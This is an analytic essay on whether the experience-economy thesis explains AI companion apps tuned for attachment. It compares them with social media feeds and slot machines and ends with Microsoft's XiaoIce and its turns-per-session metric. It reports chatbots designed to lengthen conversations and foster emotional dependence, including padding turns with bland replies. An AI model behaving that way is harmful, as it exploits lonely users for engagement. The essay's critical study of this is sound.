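# The experience economy and AI companions: does selling feelings explain products tuned for attachment?

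## What the experience-economy thesis claims and what it predicts

Two American management consultants, B. Joseph Pine II and James H. Gilmore, put forward the experience-economy thesis in 1998. They argued that goods and services were becoming cheap and interchangeable, so firms would increasingly make their money by staging memorable events and charging for the events themselves. Their examples came from theme parks, theme restaurants and children's parties.

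AI companions seem to belong on that list. A companion app is sold mainly for a simulated friendship, romance or other personal relationship with an AI character. Replika is among the best known. The app provides no goods or practical services, and users who pay are paying for how the conversation feels. General-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT are sold to help with tasks, but some people grow attached to those as well. Critics accuse the makers of both kinds of product of tuning them for emotional attachment and repeat use, and usually compare the products to social media feeds or slot machines.

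Whether the experience-economy thesis explains why AI companions are tuned for attachment depends on what Pine and Gilmore claimed and what their claims predict a companion company would do. Two other accounts compete with theirs. In one, firms gather people's attention and sell it to advertisers. In the other, firms profit from a bond that the user does not want to lose.

### The birthday cake and the admission fee

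In the Harvard Business Review article *Welcome to the Experience Economy*, Pine and Gilmore (1998) use the birthday cake to illustrate the history of economic progress. Mothers in the farm economy baked it from flour, sugar, butter and eggs that cost a few dimes. Later, mothers paid Betty Crocker a dollar or two for a packaged mix. Then busy parents ordered the finished cake from a bakery for $10 or $15. By the 1990s, they were paying $100 or more to a company such as Chuck E. Cheese's, a chain of arcade restaurants, to run the whole party, often with the cake included for free. Commodities gave way to goods, goods to services and services to experiences, and at each step the seller could charge several times more.

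The article grew into a book, *The Experience Economy* (1999), whose first chapter has the same title as the article, *Welcome to the Experience Economy*. In a later edition, the party costs up to $250. Pine's family paid $146, not including the cake, for one at an old-time farm.

A table in the article lists commodities as fungible, goods as tangible, services as intangible and experiences as "memorable". A manufacturer standardises goods and a provider customises services, while an experience is "personal". It exists only in the mind of the person having it, so no two people can have the same one. A service arrives on demand, whereas an experience is "revealed over a duration". The seller is a "stager" and the buyer, following Disney's usage, a "guest". Memory matters most because the value of an experience remains there. The book chapter gives the example of parents who take their children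 to Disney World so that the family can talk about it for months or years. By that standard, a product that people use for hours but cannot recall the next day is a poor experience, even if they found it hard to put down.

Pine and Gilmore argue that a firm sells an experience only if customers pay for the experience itself, so staging an event is not enough. Three of their own favourite examples fail this admission-fee test. The Hard Rock Cafe charged for food, Nike built its Niketown stores as a spectacle but let people in for free, and visitors to the Sharper Image, a gadget shop, enjoyed the massage chairs without paying. One business that passes is Cafe Ke'ilu in Israel (roughly, "Cafe Make Believe"), which served empty plates and mugs and charged $3 on weekdays and $6 at weekends for the social occasion.

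In a 2026 book, Pine still holds that a firm counts as selling experiences only if it charges for "the time customers spend with you." The podcast write-up *Primer on “The Transformation Economy” with Joe Pine*, from Voices of VR, quotes the book at length.

The thesis therefore excludes some products. A subscription to a companion more or less passes the test. A free chatbot funded by advertising fails it, however moving its conversations are, and so does a social media feed. An app that offers free chat but charges for extras such as a voice or pictures is harder to classify. The closest example in the article is the Mall of America, which charges for its amusement rides but lets shoppers in free.

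### How to stage an experience

Pine and Gilmore give five design principles, which they drew from firms that they thought were doing it well.

- **Theme the experience.** Customers need one clear idea around which to organise what they see. The Forum Shops in Las Vegas, a mall, carry an ancient Roman marketplace down to the storefronts.
- **Harmonise impressions with positive cues.** Every detail should support the theme. A host at the Rainforest Cafe announces that "your adventure is about to begin", where another restaurant would say that the table is ready.
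- **Eliminate negative cues.** The stager removes whatever diminishes, contradicts or distracts from the theme.
- **Mix in memorabilia.** Guests pay well above the usual price for a T-shirt that carries the date and city of the concert.
- **Engage all five senses.** The more senses an experience reaches, the more memorable it can be.

Some of this applies easily to chatbots. A text-only conversation reaches few senses, so a company following the last principle would give its AI companions voices, pictures and animated bodies. Memorabilia would be keepsakes of the relationship.

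The rule about negative cues leads the thesis to predict agreeable characters when the theme is companionship. Gilmore gave a trade journalist two examples of negative cues, an overflowing waste paper basket and a staff member who does not smile (Cramer, 2013, *Customer experience*). A companion character that sulks, contradicts the user or keeps mentioning that it is software is comparable to the unsmiling staff member, and a stager would fix it. The prediction depends on the theme, though, since a user who picks a sarcastic vampire presumably wants sarcasm.

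The article also warns against "overservicing", which spoils an experience with attention the guest did not ask for. Its example is airline pilots who wake napping passengers to announce that Toledo is off to the right of the aircraft. A companion app that sends unprompted messages to users who have put their phones away at least risks doing the same, and a careful stager would hold back.

Finally, experiences lose their appeal when repeated. In 1998 Pine and Gilmore reported that the Rainforest Cafe and Planet Hollywood were in trouble because guests found nothing new on a second visit, while Disney kept adding attractions and had just opened a new park. In the later edition of the book chapter, they add that Planet Hollywood's sales per restaurant had plummeted and it had closed many locations, and that Disney had let Tomorrowland, its park area about the future, grow badly out of date.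 A company that stages experiences has to keep paying for novelty, which for a companion company would mean new characters, storylines and things to do together.

The article sorts experiences by how actively the guest takes part and how fully the event surrounds the guest. It counts visiting Disney World and gambling in a Las Vegas casino among the richest experiences because they have something of every type. It also lists "Internet chat rooms" among the new genres of experience that technology had made possible, so the thesis already covered conversation on a screen.

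### Customers who pay for a lasting change

Pine and Gilmore put another stage above experiences, which they called "transformations", in which customers pay for a lasting change in themselves. Pine's book *The Transformation Economy*, published in February 2026, is about this stage. The seller is now a "guide" and the buyer an "aspirant".

The difference lies in what counts as success. In *The New You Business*, Bettencourt, Pine and colleagues (2022) present Profile, an American weight-loss franchise, as a model. A member takes a pledge and then talks to a coach for half an hour a week for a year. The talks may be pleasant, but the measure of success is whether the member loses weight. (Gilmore, a co-author, once spoke at a Profile conference for a fee, then joined and lost 50 pounds.) Pine also suggests tying the price to the result, through money-back guarantees and fees that depend on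 the outcome.

A successful transformation also ends. In *An Excerpt from The Transformation Economy*, Pine describes a twelve-step journey that begins with someone living an ordinary life and finishes with that person returning to it, changed. Repeat business is still possible, since a new aspiration can start the cycle again. But under this scheme, a firm that sells a companion as a cure for loneliness, or as practice for shy people, would have to meet a hard standard. It would regard the users who made friends and stopped needing the app as its best results.

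The first edition of the book already had a chapter on transformations, which recent editions call "The Customer Is the Product". Pine and Gilmore mean that the firm sells customers a better version of themselves, whereas critics of advertising-funded media use almost the same words to mean that the firm sells its users to someone else.

### Sociologists and critics

Sociologists had noticed the trade in feelings earlier, and less enthusiastically. Arlie Hochschild's *The Managed Heart* (1983) is a study of flight attendants whose employer, Delta Air Lines, trained them to smile sincerely. Hochschild called this emotional labour: managing one's own feelings, for a wage, to produce a feeling in somebody else. Gilmore sees a missing smile as a flaw in the staging, while Hochschild asks how having to produce the smile wears on the worker. An AI character can be patient at four in the morning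 without tiring any attendant, which removes one practical limit on how much warmth a firm can supply.

Eva Illouz argues in *Cold Intimacies* (2007) and in *Emotions as Commodities* (2018), a collection she edited, that modern capitalism and modern emotional life shaped each other. Firms sell moods, intimacy and self-improvement, and people learn to manage their private relationships with the habits of the market. This describes the conditions in which companion apps developed, but it does not predict which features a particular company will build.

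The main criticism of Pine and Gilmore is that their thesis has the same weakness. Harmon (2018) writes in *Leisure studies is for experience, not for industry* that "if everything is an experience, then nothing is". His objections are mostly moral. He opposes putting a price on things that people used to do for free, and he quotes Pine and Gilmore's own forecast that commerce will take over more and more of what people once got outside it. Friendship sold as a product would be a fairly clear example. Harmon also predicts that the experience economy will fail to keep its customers because they will eventually realise "they are being had".

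Trine Bille, an economist at Copenhagen Business School, found a similar problem when considering how to measure the experience economy. In *The Nordic Approach to the Experience Economy*, Bille (2010) writes that Pine and Gilmore's tradition treats an experience as purely subjective, something that "can be attached to anything". Her harsher conclusion, that the experience economy cannot be defined consistently, applies to the version that Nordic governments adopted as a development policy, which mixed Pine and Gilmore's theory with two others. But her borderline cases are a problem for every version. For example, pets give many people great joy and a whole industry supplies them, yet nobody counts keeping a pet as part of the experience economy.

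The same difficulty affects claims about growth. The book chapter reports that output in American "experiential" industries grew by 7.5% a year between 1959 and 2009, compared with a little over 7% for services. Employment grew by 2.2% a year, compared with 2.0%. These differences are small, and they depend on how Pine and Gilmore's own firm classified the industries. Bille found that experiences made up a steady 13–14% of Danish household spending from 1994 to 2004 and rose to about 15–16% in the next two years, with most of the growth in a few areas such as travel and computer games.

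Harmon and Bille are right about the loose version of the thesis. If any product that gives somebody a feeling counts as an experience, then every companion app confirms the thesis, and so would a product with the opposite design. Testing the thesis requires stating beforehand what it rules out. The strict version makes several predictions, any of which a company could fail to meet. It predicts that users pay for the experience itself, and that they enjoy it and remember it afterwards. It also predicts that the firm keeps the experience fresh and removes whatever clashes with the theme, including unwelcome interruptions.

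### Endings, length and the peak–end rule

If memory is the product, the thesis might also predict that a stager will care about what people remember. According to the peak–end rule in psychology, people remember an episode mainly by its most intense moment and its ending, and give little weight to its length.

Daniel Kahneman, Barbara Fredrickson and colleagues tested this in 1993 with cold water. Volunteers held one hand in water at 14°C for 60 seconds. In a separate trial, they did the same with the other hand, then kept it in for another 30 seconds while the water warmed by about one degree, which was still unpleasant. When asked which trial they would repeat, more than two thirds chose the longer one, which involved more discomfort in total but ended less unpleasantly. Donald Redelmeier and Kahneman found the same pattern in colonoscopy patients in 1996. How painful patients later thought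 the procedure had been depended on the worst moment and the last few minutes, and hardly at all on its length, which ranged from a few minutes to over an hour. In a later randomised trial, doctors added a few milder minutes at the end for half the patients, and those patients remembered the procedure as less unpleasant.

The evidence is thinner for pleasant experiences. Amy Do and colleagues reported in 2008 that children who got a chocolate bar on Halloween were happier with their haul than children who got the same bar and then a piece of gum, so a weak ending seems to drag down a good experience too. But when Simon Kemp and colleagues followed students through their holidays, also in 2008, the rule did no better than simpler ones at predicting how happy the students remembered being, and the most memorable day was a better guide. A holiday lasts a week or so, while a relationship with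 an AI character can last for months, over hundreds of conversations, and it is not obvious what would count as its "end" while it is still going on. Applying the rule to single conversations therefore seems reasonable, but applying it to the whole relationship is a guess.

With the peak–end rule as a premise, the thesis predicts that a companion company will try to end conversations well and will have no interest in length for its own sake. A good twenty-minute conversation with a warm goodbye should serve the company better than a rambling two-hour one.

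But Pine and Gilmore do not share this premise, and their favourite example contradicts it. The 1998 article recalls an episode of the sitcom *Taxi* in which Iggy, normally a terrible driver, decides to become the best in the world. He serves sandwiches, gives tours and sings Sinatra. One passenger enjoys the ride so much that he asks to go round the block again, and pays more for worse transport. On this view, a longer ride gives the passenger more of what he came for. Pine and Gilmore have made the same point repeatedly since. They write in *The Rise of the Experience Economy* that "time is the currency of experiences", and Gilmore told Cramer that the whole point is to get customers to spend more time with you. In the book chapter, the pair report with open delight that visitors to American Girl Place, a doll shop, stay for more than four hours on average.

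Flat-fee pricing complicates the thesis, however. In an interview for Blooloop's *Joe Pine and the evolution of The Experience Economy*, Pine proposed that firms work out the "money value of time", meaning what a guest spends per minute. A cinema ticket came to about 10 cents a minute, a Disney park to about 20 cents, and bungee jumping to dollars. Iggy's passenger paid by the meter, so a second lap brought in a second fare, but a subscriber pays the same however long they chat. For example, someone who pays $20 a month and chats for an hour a day is paying about one cent a minute. Every extra minute lowers that rate, so a flat-fee companion that gets its users to talk for longer looks cheaper by Pine's measure.

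Long conversations therefore do not refute the thesis as Pine and Gilmore state it, at least where users want them and the firm can charge for them. They count only against the version that adds the peak–end rule.

### Attention and attachment

In the attention economy, firms gather users' time and attention and sell them to advertisers. The economist Herbert Simon pointed out in 1971 that information uses up its recipients' attention, so attention becomes scarce as information becomes plentiful. Tim Wu's history *The Attention Merchants* (2016) traces the business model back to New York newspapers of the 1830s that sold for a penny, below cost, and made the money back on advertisements.

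On this account, advertisers pay, and the firm maximises the minutes people spend because each minute is room for another advertisement. Enjoyment helps as long as it keeps people there, but so would irritation or suspense. It doesn't matter whether anybody remembers the experience. When people leave, the firm has less time to sell to advertisers, so it has a reason to remove natural stopping points and to call people back when they drift off.

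Pine and Gilmore's vocabulary can make the experience economy sound like the attention economy. The subtitle of their 2019 edition is *Competing for Customer Time, Attention, and Money*, and they name the smartphone as every business's main competitor. The two accounts differ in who pays, the customer or a third party such as an advertiser. This matters for AI companies because every reply uses computing power that the firm must pay for. A longer conversation can cover that expense when advertisers pay, but it only adds to the firm's costs when a subscriber pays a flat fee. A young company without advertisements may still try to increase the time people spend with its product because investors value it by its usage, in which case the third party is a venture capitalist. This arrangement fits the attention economy more loosely, but it would produce much the same product.

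The other rival, here called the attachment account, has no founding text. On this account, companion firms profit from a user's bond with one particular character that the user does not want to lose. It combines the economic idea of switching costs, meaning what a customer gives up by changing supplier, with the psychological idea of attachment. Psychologists since John Bowlby have described attachment as a tie to a specific individual whose absence causes distress and whom a stranger cannot replace. A companion app that has stored the name of a user's sister and conversations from last winter gives the user both a switching cost and an attachment. Even if a rival app has a better model and a lower price, switching to it means losing that character.

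If this is right, users pay, usually by subscription, partly for the relationship to continue. The firm would build features that accumulate history. Users would not need to enjoy every conversation, just as people don't enjoy every phone call with their families. They would show distress if they lost the character, or even if it changed.

The distinction between this and the experience economy is not entirely clear, because companies that stage experiences well also learn about their guests. Pine told Blooloop that he admired a wearable device from the cruise company Carnival that records what passengers like to drink and with whom, so that each cruise is better than the last. This creates a switching cost, since passengers who change cruise lines have to explain their preferences again, but they don't usually grieve over the change.

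### Four questions for every case

Four questions help to tell the accounts apart, and each of the cases that follow gets the same ones.

Asking who pays is the admission-fee test with the alternatives made explicit. The payer and the user can be different people even in the experience business. Discovery Zone, a chain of play centres for children's parties, failed partly because it gave little thought to the adults who paid.

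Companies tend to get more of what they measure. Engagement is measured use of a product, such as messages sent, minutes spent or days active. Session length is how long one conversation lasts, in turns or minutes. Retention is the share of users who remain after a given number of days, and churn is the share who leave in a given period. A firm that tries to lengthen sessions is doing something different from a firm that monitors churn, even if both use the word "engagement".

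Heavy use does not show whether users enjoy and remember what they get. Psychologists distinguish wanting, the urge to have something again, from liking, the pleasure of having it, and either can occur without the other. Heavy use driven by wanting alone would fit the attention account but not the experience account, which requires liking.

Companies close products, change them and lock users out, and users also leave by choice. Their reactions to these events are some of the best evidence about what they had been buying.

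| | Selling experiences | Selling attention | Attachment account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays? | The user, for the experience itself | Advertisers, or investors who reward usage | The user, to keep the relationship going |
| What does the firm measure? | Satisfaction and spending per visit | Minutes, messages and days active | Retention and churn |
| Do users enjoy and remember it? | Both | Neither is necessary | They remember a shared history; enjoyment can vary |
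| What happens when it stops? | Disappointment, then another show | Boredom, then another feed | Distress, and substitutes do not help |

Some commonly cited evidence does little to distinguish the three explanations. For example, all three predict agreeable characters. A firm that stages experiences wants them because an unfriendly character would spoil the theme, one that sells attention because flattered people keep typing, and one that depends on attachment because people bond with those who are kind to them. A monthly subscription rules out a pure advertising business but fits the other two explanations.

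Users' reactions to changes in the product are better evidence. Planet Hollywood lost its guests because nothing was different on the second visit. If companion apps work like theme restaurants, users should welcome a new version of a character, or at worst be indifferent to it. But if users are attached to the character, the same update could make it feel like a stranger.

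## Social media feeds and slot machines as comparisons

People who call companion apps addictive usually have a social media feed or a slot machine in mind. Advertisers pay for the feed, while slot machine players pay a little with each press of the button. Both have existed long enough for researchers to learn what customers get out of them and how people react when they stop using them.

### How a feed turns minutes into revenue

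A feed is an endless list of posts with an advertisement every so often. Its revenue is roughly the time people spend scrolling, multiplied by the number of advertisements they see per minute and the price advertisers pay for each. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, took in $59.36 billion from advertising in the second quarter of 2026, or about $650 million a day, according to PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026). Users write the posts for free and showing one more costs Meta very little, so an extra minute of scrolling is almost all profit, unlike an extra minute with a chatbot.

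Companies can increase revenue without increasing the time people spend on a feed, as Facebook's 2018 overhaul of its News Feed illustrates. Comments, likes and shares had been falling through 2017, according to Newser's *Facebook Tweaked Its News Feed, Saw 'Unhealthy Side Effects'*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal investigation of internal documents. In January 2018 the company announced that it would start ranking posts by how likely they were to produce "meaningful social interactions". Adam Mosseri, who ran News Feed at the time, wrote in *Facebook Recently Announced a Major Update to News Feed; Here’s What’s Changing* (2018) that the aim was a feed "more about connecting with people and less about consuming media in isolation". Nieman Lab (2018) reported that he also warned publishers and businesses that they would lose space to posts from friends and family.

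A firm that sells attention can have a reason to give up some of its users' time, provided that the time it keeps brings in more from advertisers. Facebook's investors were nervous after Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, told them that changes to the site had already cut the time people spent on it by roughly 50 million hours a day, a figure that Nieman Lab took from the company's earnings release. This was around two minutes for each of its 1.4 billion or so daily users. But Zuckerberg expected the remaining time to be worth more. "When you care about something, you're willing to see ads to experience it," he told analysts, according to *Facebook Aims to Soothe Wall Street Over News Feed Changes*.

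To rank posts this way, Facebook had to turn "meaningful" into a number. *What the Facebook Papers Taught Us About Affect and Design*, citing the Journal's reporting, lists one point for a like, five for an emoji reaction or a reshare without text, and 30 for a significant comment or a message. Facebook then multiplied the points according to how the people involved were connected. Before those multipliers, four significant comments outscored a hundred likes, whether the commenters were praising the author or insulting him. Engineers built the first version in just over a month, according to an internal note that CNN described. Facebook told CNN that the change was based on a significant amount of research and that the company had tested various versions before launch.

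Interactions picked up again, but some were quarrels. The Wall Street Journal (2021) describes an email in which Jonah Peretti, the head of the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained about which posts now did well. A BuzzFeed post about things that white people are guilty of saying had received 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people criticising BuzzFeed or arguing with each other about race. BuzzFeed's articles about self-care and animals struggled to reach readers. Peretti had a stake in the matter because his business depended on Facebook traffic. But Nieman Lab (2021) cites a 2019 report that also found the change had pushed up articles on abortion, religion and guns, and that the "angry" emoji dominated many pages.

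Facebook was slow to reduce the weight it gave emoji reactions. Staff proposed a cut in 2019, but the company dropped the idea at the last moment. In 2020 it lowered the weight to one and a half times that of a like, according to The Hill's *Facebook formula gave anger five times weight of likes, documents show*.

Facebook wanted to reward closeness and counted comments as a sign of it, but people also comment when they are furious. A companion app firm could easily make the same mistake by treating a long exchange of messages as evidence of a good relationship, since people may also write a great deal when they are lonely or upset.

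### What happens when people stop scrolling

If feeds gave people the enjoyable experiences that Pine and Gilmore describe, users should be somewhat worse off without them. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) tested this in the weeks before the 2020 US presidential election. The researchers recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users who spent at least 15 minutes a day on the platform and were willing to leave it for $25 a week. They offered a randomly chosen 27% of them $150 to stay away for six weeks, and the rest $25 to stay away for only the first week. At the end, both groups reported how often they had felt happy, depressed or anxious in the past four weeks.

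People who stayed away for longer felt slightly better. Leaving Facebook improved an index of the three answers by 0.060 standard deviations, enough to move a typical user from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd. Leaving Instagram improved it by 0.041, which was no longer statistically significant after the researchers corrected for testing several outcomes. Women aged 18 to 24 gained 0.111 from leaving Instagram, but the researchers had not planned that comparison. For comparison, psychological treatments such as cognitive behavioural therapy and mindfulness improve well-being by 0.27 on average.

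Some participants also let the researchers log which apps they used. Those who left Facebook spent 37 fewer minutes a day on it but only nine fewer minutes on all their apps combined. Those who left Instagram spent 20 fewer minutes a day on it and moved essentially all of that time to other apps. This roughly fits the attention-economy account, in which another feed quickly replaces the one a person leaves.

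Fewer than 1% of the people Meta invited to the experiment took part, and people who agree to leave Facebook for $25 a week are probably less devoted to it than those who refuse. Several authors worked for Meta, although the independent academics had the final say over the analysis and the text.

In an earlier experiment, published in 2020, Allcott, Gentzkow and two colleagues paid people to leave Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections. These people also reported feeling a little better, and after the payments ended, they used Facebook about a fifth less than the comparison group. By contrast, people who go a month without seeing a close friend do not usually want to see less of that friend afterwards.

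In a separate 2022 study, Allcott, Gentzkow and Lena Song estimated that self-control problems account for 31% of social media use. They inferred this from how people responded to tools for limiting their own phone use and to payments for cutting down. The estimate depends on their economic model, but it suggests that for a good part of the time people spend on feeds, they want to use them without much liking it.

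### A trap that needs other people

People who feel no worse without a platform may still demand money to leave it, partly because everyone else is still there. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025) separated this effect from the pleasure of using the product. They asked college students how much they would need to be paid to give up TikTok or Instagram for four weeks while other students kept using it, and then how much they would value having everyone at their university leave together. The answers could have real consequences, which gave students a reason to be honest.

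In the 2023 working-paper version of the study, the average user wanted $59 to leave TikTok and $47 to leave Instagram if everyone else stayed. Yet users would have paid $28 for everyone to leave TikTok, and $10 for everyone to leave Instagram. Part of the $59 compensates the user for being the only one who has left, a disadvantage that TikTok itself creates. The usual economic measure would still count the full $59 as TikTok's value to the user. After accounting for this disadvantage, Bursztyn and colleagues found that the platforms made students worse off on average.

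A one-to-one companion cannot trap people in this way. A student without TikTok misses what classmates are talking about, but nobody is left out for not knowing what someone else's Replika said. If every other user quit, the character would still be just as good company, provided the firm stayed in business.

Other people's use could still matter indirectly. If many people spent their evenings with AI characters, their friends would find it harder to get anyone to come out, and might turn to a companion app themselves for lack of company. People quitting the app would solve that problem only if they then went out with their friends. When companion users say they wish the product did not exist but keep using it, their behavior therefore needs a different explanation from that of TikTok users who say the same. They may stay out of habit, loneliness or a bond with the character.

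### How the social media trials ended

Lawyers for young users have argued in American courts that the design of feeds encourages compulsive use. They focus on design because Section 230 of the 1996 Communications Decency Act protects platforms from liability for what their users post. In the first of these cases to reach a jury, a 20-year-old woman named Kaley sued Meta and Google's YouTube in Los Angeles. In March 2026, the jury found that the companies' negligence was a substantial factor in harming her and awarded $6 million, half of it in punitive damages. The features at issue included infinite scroll and autoplay, and the jury also faulted the companies for failing to warn users, as Scientific American (2026) reported. The judge refused a new trial in June, and both companies appealed in July, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media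 addiction* (2026).

The cases due to follow ended without verdicts. The next two teenagers settled or dropped their claims, and the first school district chosen for trial settled with all the companies, according to Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression* (2026). Jury selection for a second Los Angeles trial began on October 28. The two plaintiffs, aged 16 and 18, said they had started on YouTube as early as age three. TikTok and YouTube had already settled with both, and Meta settled with the second plaintiff that Friday. Snap, the last defendant, settled the following Monday, according to Reuters' *Snap settles with two teens during trial testing claims social media caused* (2026).

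The largest outcome was also a settlement. State attorneys general had sued Meta, and the trial began on August 18. Eight days later, a federal judge entered an agreement under which Meta, which denies liability, will pay up to about $17 billion over ten years. According to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026), users under 18 will have a default limit of two hours a day and a block between midnight and 6 a.m., which only a parent can lift, and Meta may not show them how many likes a post has received. The terms also require pauses after 60 and 90 minutes of use in a day.

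A single verdict, now under appeal, does not establish that feeds are addictive, and neither does a settlement, since companies settle for many reasons. The details of the Meta agreement are more useful for the comparison with companions, because the agreement was written for scrolling and a companion app consists almost entirely of conversation. Time that a teenager spends messaging does not count towards the two-hour limit, as PPC Land explains. The limits become stricter if Snap, TikTok and YouTube adopt similar ones, along with any new platform that grows large enough among teenagers, but the definition of a new platform excludes products whose main function is an AI chatbot.

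### What slot machine players pay for

The comparison with slot machines usually rests on unpredictable rewards. In experiments by the American psychologist B. F. Skinner, animals kept pecking or pressing a lever most persistently when food arrived after an unpredictable number of attempts. Skinner pointed out that slot machines work this way. Critics apply the same idea to feeds and chatbots because a feed sometimes has something good at the top and a chatbot's next reply is sometimes unusually touching.

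*Addiction by Design* (2012), by the anthropologist Natasha Dow Schüll, draws on 15 years of research in Las Vegas, including interviews with gamblers and with the people who design and manage the machines. A player named Mollie told Schüll that she played not to win but to stay in "that machine zone where nothing else matters". Others described a similar absorbed state in which they lost track of time, money and their own bodies. A big win even irritated some players, because it interrupted the game.

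Machine makers and casinos measure "time on device", how long a player stays at the machine. It matters to them because a player's average loss per hour is the number of bets per hour times the size of each bet times the share of the money bet the machine keeps. For example, someone who makes 600 one-dollar bets an hour on a machine that keeps 8% will lose $48 an hour on average, so $100 will last about two hours.

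The same 8% can feel very different depending on how the machine pays out. Most players run out of money quickly on a machine that pays rare jackpots, but they lose it more evenly and play for longer on one that makes frequent small payouts. Many modern machines let a player bet on dozens of lines at once, which raises the share of spins that pay something. The machine plays a cheerful tune even when a player bets a dollar and gets 30 cents back, a loss of 70 cents.

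A slot machine, like Iggy's taxi, earns more the longer a customer stays. It is therefore a closer comparison for an app that charges by the message or sells random rewards than for one that charges a flat subscription.

Slot machine players also have different reasons from companion users. Several of the people Schüll interviewed looked after customers or clients at work, and they liked the machines because playing let them get away from other people, with nobody to look after. Companion users want something like another person, though some also like that it makes few demands.

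### Does forgettable play count against Pine and Gilmore?

Pine and Gilmore list gambling in a Las Vegas casino among the richest experiences, and slot machines meet several of their criteria well. Players pay for the activity itself, take an active part in it, and become completely absorbed. Slot machines do especially well on Pine's "money value of time". A player losing $48 an hour spends 80 cents a minute, about four times what Pine calculated for a Disney park.

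But their experiences also have to be memorable, and long sessions in the machine zone leave little to remember. The psychologist Durand Jacobs reported in the 1980s that compulsive gamblers were much more likely than others to describe trances and memory gaps while gambling. Yet Mike Dixon and colleagues found in 2018 that people who became more absorbed in a game with many betting lines tended to enjoy it more. So the sessions may be enjoyable without leaving much memory, or perhaps any later sense that the money was well spent.

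Pine and Gilmore could reply that they meant the whole trip, including the hotel, the shows and the friends who came along, which a tourist may well talk about for years. But Schüll concentrated on Las Vegas residents who gambled often, some of them in supermarkets and petrol stations, where little was staged. The machines also brought in most of the casino industry's profits, more than 85% according to a 2003 estimate by the head of its trade association.

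The tourist's slot machine trip fits Pine and Gilmore's thesis, but the local's nightly play counts against it. People can pay directly and repeatedly for hours of absorption that they barely remember, so payment alone doesn't show that a firm is selling experiences in their sense. A companion app subscription likewise meets the admission-fee test, but it doesn't show whether the subscriber will remember the conversations or be glad to have had them.

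Norway removed all of its slot machines in July 2007. The researcher Ingeborg Lund surveyed players before and after, and found that they gambled less often and had fewer gambling problems afterward, with little sign that they had switched to other games. In the Facebook and Instagram experiments, by contrast, people moved most of their time to other apps, perhaps because a phone always has another app on it.

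| | Social media feeds | Slot machines |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays? | Advertisers | The player, with every bet |
| What does the firm measure? | Time spent, comments, reactions and advertisements seen | Time on device and money bet |
| Do users enjoy and remember it? | Some enjoyment, but people feel slightly better after leaving | Absorption and relief, with little memory of the play |
| What happens when it stops? | People move to other apps, and some use the feed less when they return | In Norway, less gambling and fewer problems |

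People who lose access to a social media feed or a slot machine may be bored or restless, but they don't seem to mourn a particular feed or machine. If users of companion apps do mourn a particular character, neither comparison explains their grief.

### Is an attachment economy replacing the attention economy?

Some critics think AI companions belong to a new kind of economy. The Center for Humane Technology, an American non-profit that has long campaigned against addictive social media, calls it the attachment economy, and others call it an intimacy economy. The center's *Welcome to the Attachment Economy* (2026) presents it as the next stage of the same extractive business as social media. In the center's view, social media turned people's focus into a commodity, and chatbots are now doing the same to "our capacity for human connection and bonding".

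Zak Stein, a guest of the Center for Humane Technology, makes a stronger version of the claim. He thinks harm from chatbots is widespread and follows from systems designed to exploit people's need for attachment. AI companies treat the widely reported cases as rare exceptions that they can prevent by adjusting their models. Muldoon and Parke (2025) make an argument similar to Stein's in *Cruel companionship*, writing that companion products promise intimacy while their structure rules out a genuinely reciprocal relationship.

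Other critics see less of a break between social media and AI companions. The New Statesman (2026) groups both with dating apps and therapy apps in a single "loneliness economy", which sells people back the connection they feel they have lost. Facebook's history partly supports this view. In 2018 Zuckerberg was already promising that personal connection would bring in advertising money, so selling attention and selling bonding are less distinct than the Center suggests.

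The attachment economy is also a larger claim than the attachment account, because it means that one kind of economy is replacing another. The attachment account is only about how a particular firm makes its money, and it could be true of Replika even if nothing else in the economy had changed.

For a firm to be selling attachment rather than attention, the bond itself would have to bring in the money. If a firm uses an affectionate character to keep people talking and then sells advertisements beside the conversation, it is still in the attention economy, with a more effective way of gathering attention. A firm that sells attachment should also be content with a subscriber who says good morning to the same character every day for five years and then gets on with the day, whereas a firm that sells attention would want that subscriber to stay for another half an hour.

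Succession would also require the older business to be declining, and Meta's advertising revenue shows little sign of that. Companion apps could grow very large without replacing feeds, just as television did not end radio, so "succession" is the weakest part of the claim.

Companion apps do seem to give firms a new power over customers, one that feeds and slot machines never have, because the firm controls the other half of the relationship. Someone who uses Facebook to keep in touch with a sister could still phone her if Facebook closed. A companion character exists only as long as the firm keeps it running, and the firm can change its personality or raise the price of access.

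## XiaoIce and Chai: chatbots tuned for conversation length and return visits

A companion firm controls its character's side of every conversation, so someone there has to decide what makes one reply better than another. Developers at Microsoft and the start-up Chai Research have published how they did this. Microsoft launched the chatbot XiaoIce in China in 2014, and Chai Research launched its app, Chai, in 2021. Both ran on models that look primitive in 2026, but the developers named the metrics they wanted to raise, tested changes on real users and reported the results.

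### XiaoIce and the length of a session

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2018) write in *The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot* that Microsoft built XiaoIce to form "long-term, emotional connections" with its users. By July 2018 it had 660 million of them in five countries. On the Chinese messaging service WeChat, its character was an 18-year-old girl who was affectionate, reliable and funny. Microsoft chose this character after analysing millions of people's conversations and finding that those who did not swear, bully or make inappropriate requests were mostly young women.

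Zhou and colleagues illustrate the aim with one man's conversations over about two months. In his first session he tried out the chatbot's features. Within two weeks he was discussing a Japanese comic, and after seven weeks he was talking to XiaoIce almost every day. In session 71 he told it that a woman had just turned him down. By then XiaoIce was his first choice when he needed someone to talk to.

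Microsoft measured XiaoIce's success by conversation turns per session, the average number of exchanges between the user and the chatbot in one conversation. The first version averaged 5 turns, and the 2018 version averaged 23. The best chatbots in a competition run by Amazon averaged 14.6, and conversations between people averaged 9 in a Microsoft study. Zhou and colleagues present exceeding the human average as an achievement, although people often stop talking because they have said what they wanted to say.

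A chatbot can inflate its number of turns per session with bland replies. If it answers "I don't understand, what do you mean?", many users will try again, which adds a turn. Zhou and colleagues therefore averaged the figure over millions of users and one to six months, reasoning that people who keep getting bland replies will talk less in later sessions or stop coming. Averaging doesn't fully solve the problem, because users who quit also drop out of the average. Microsoft also tracked the number of active users, which would fall if people quit.

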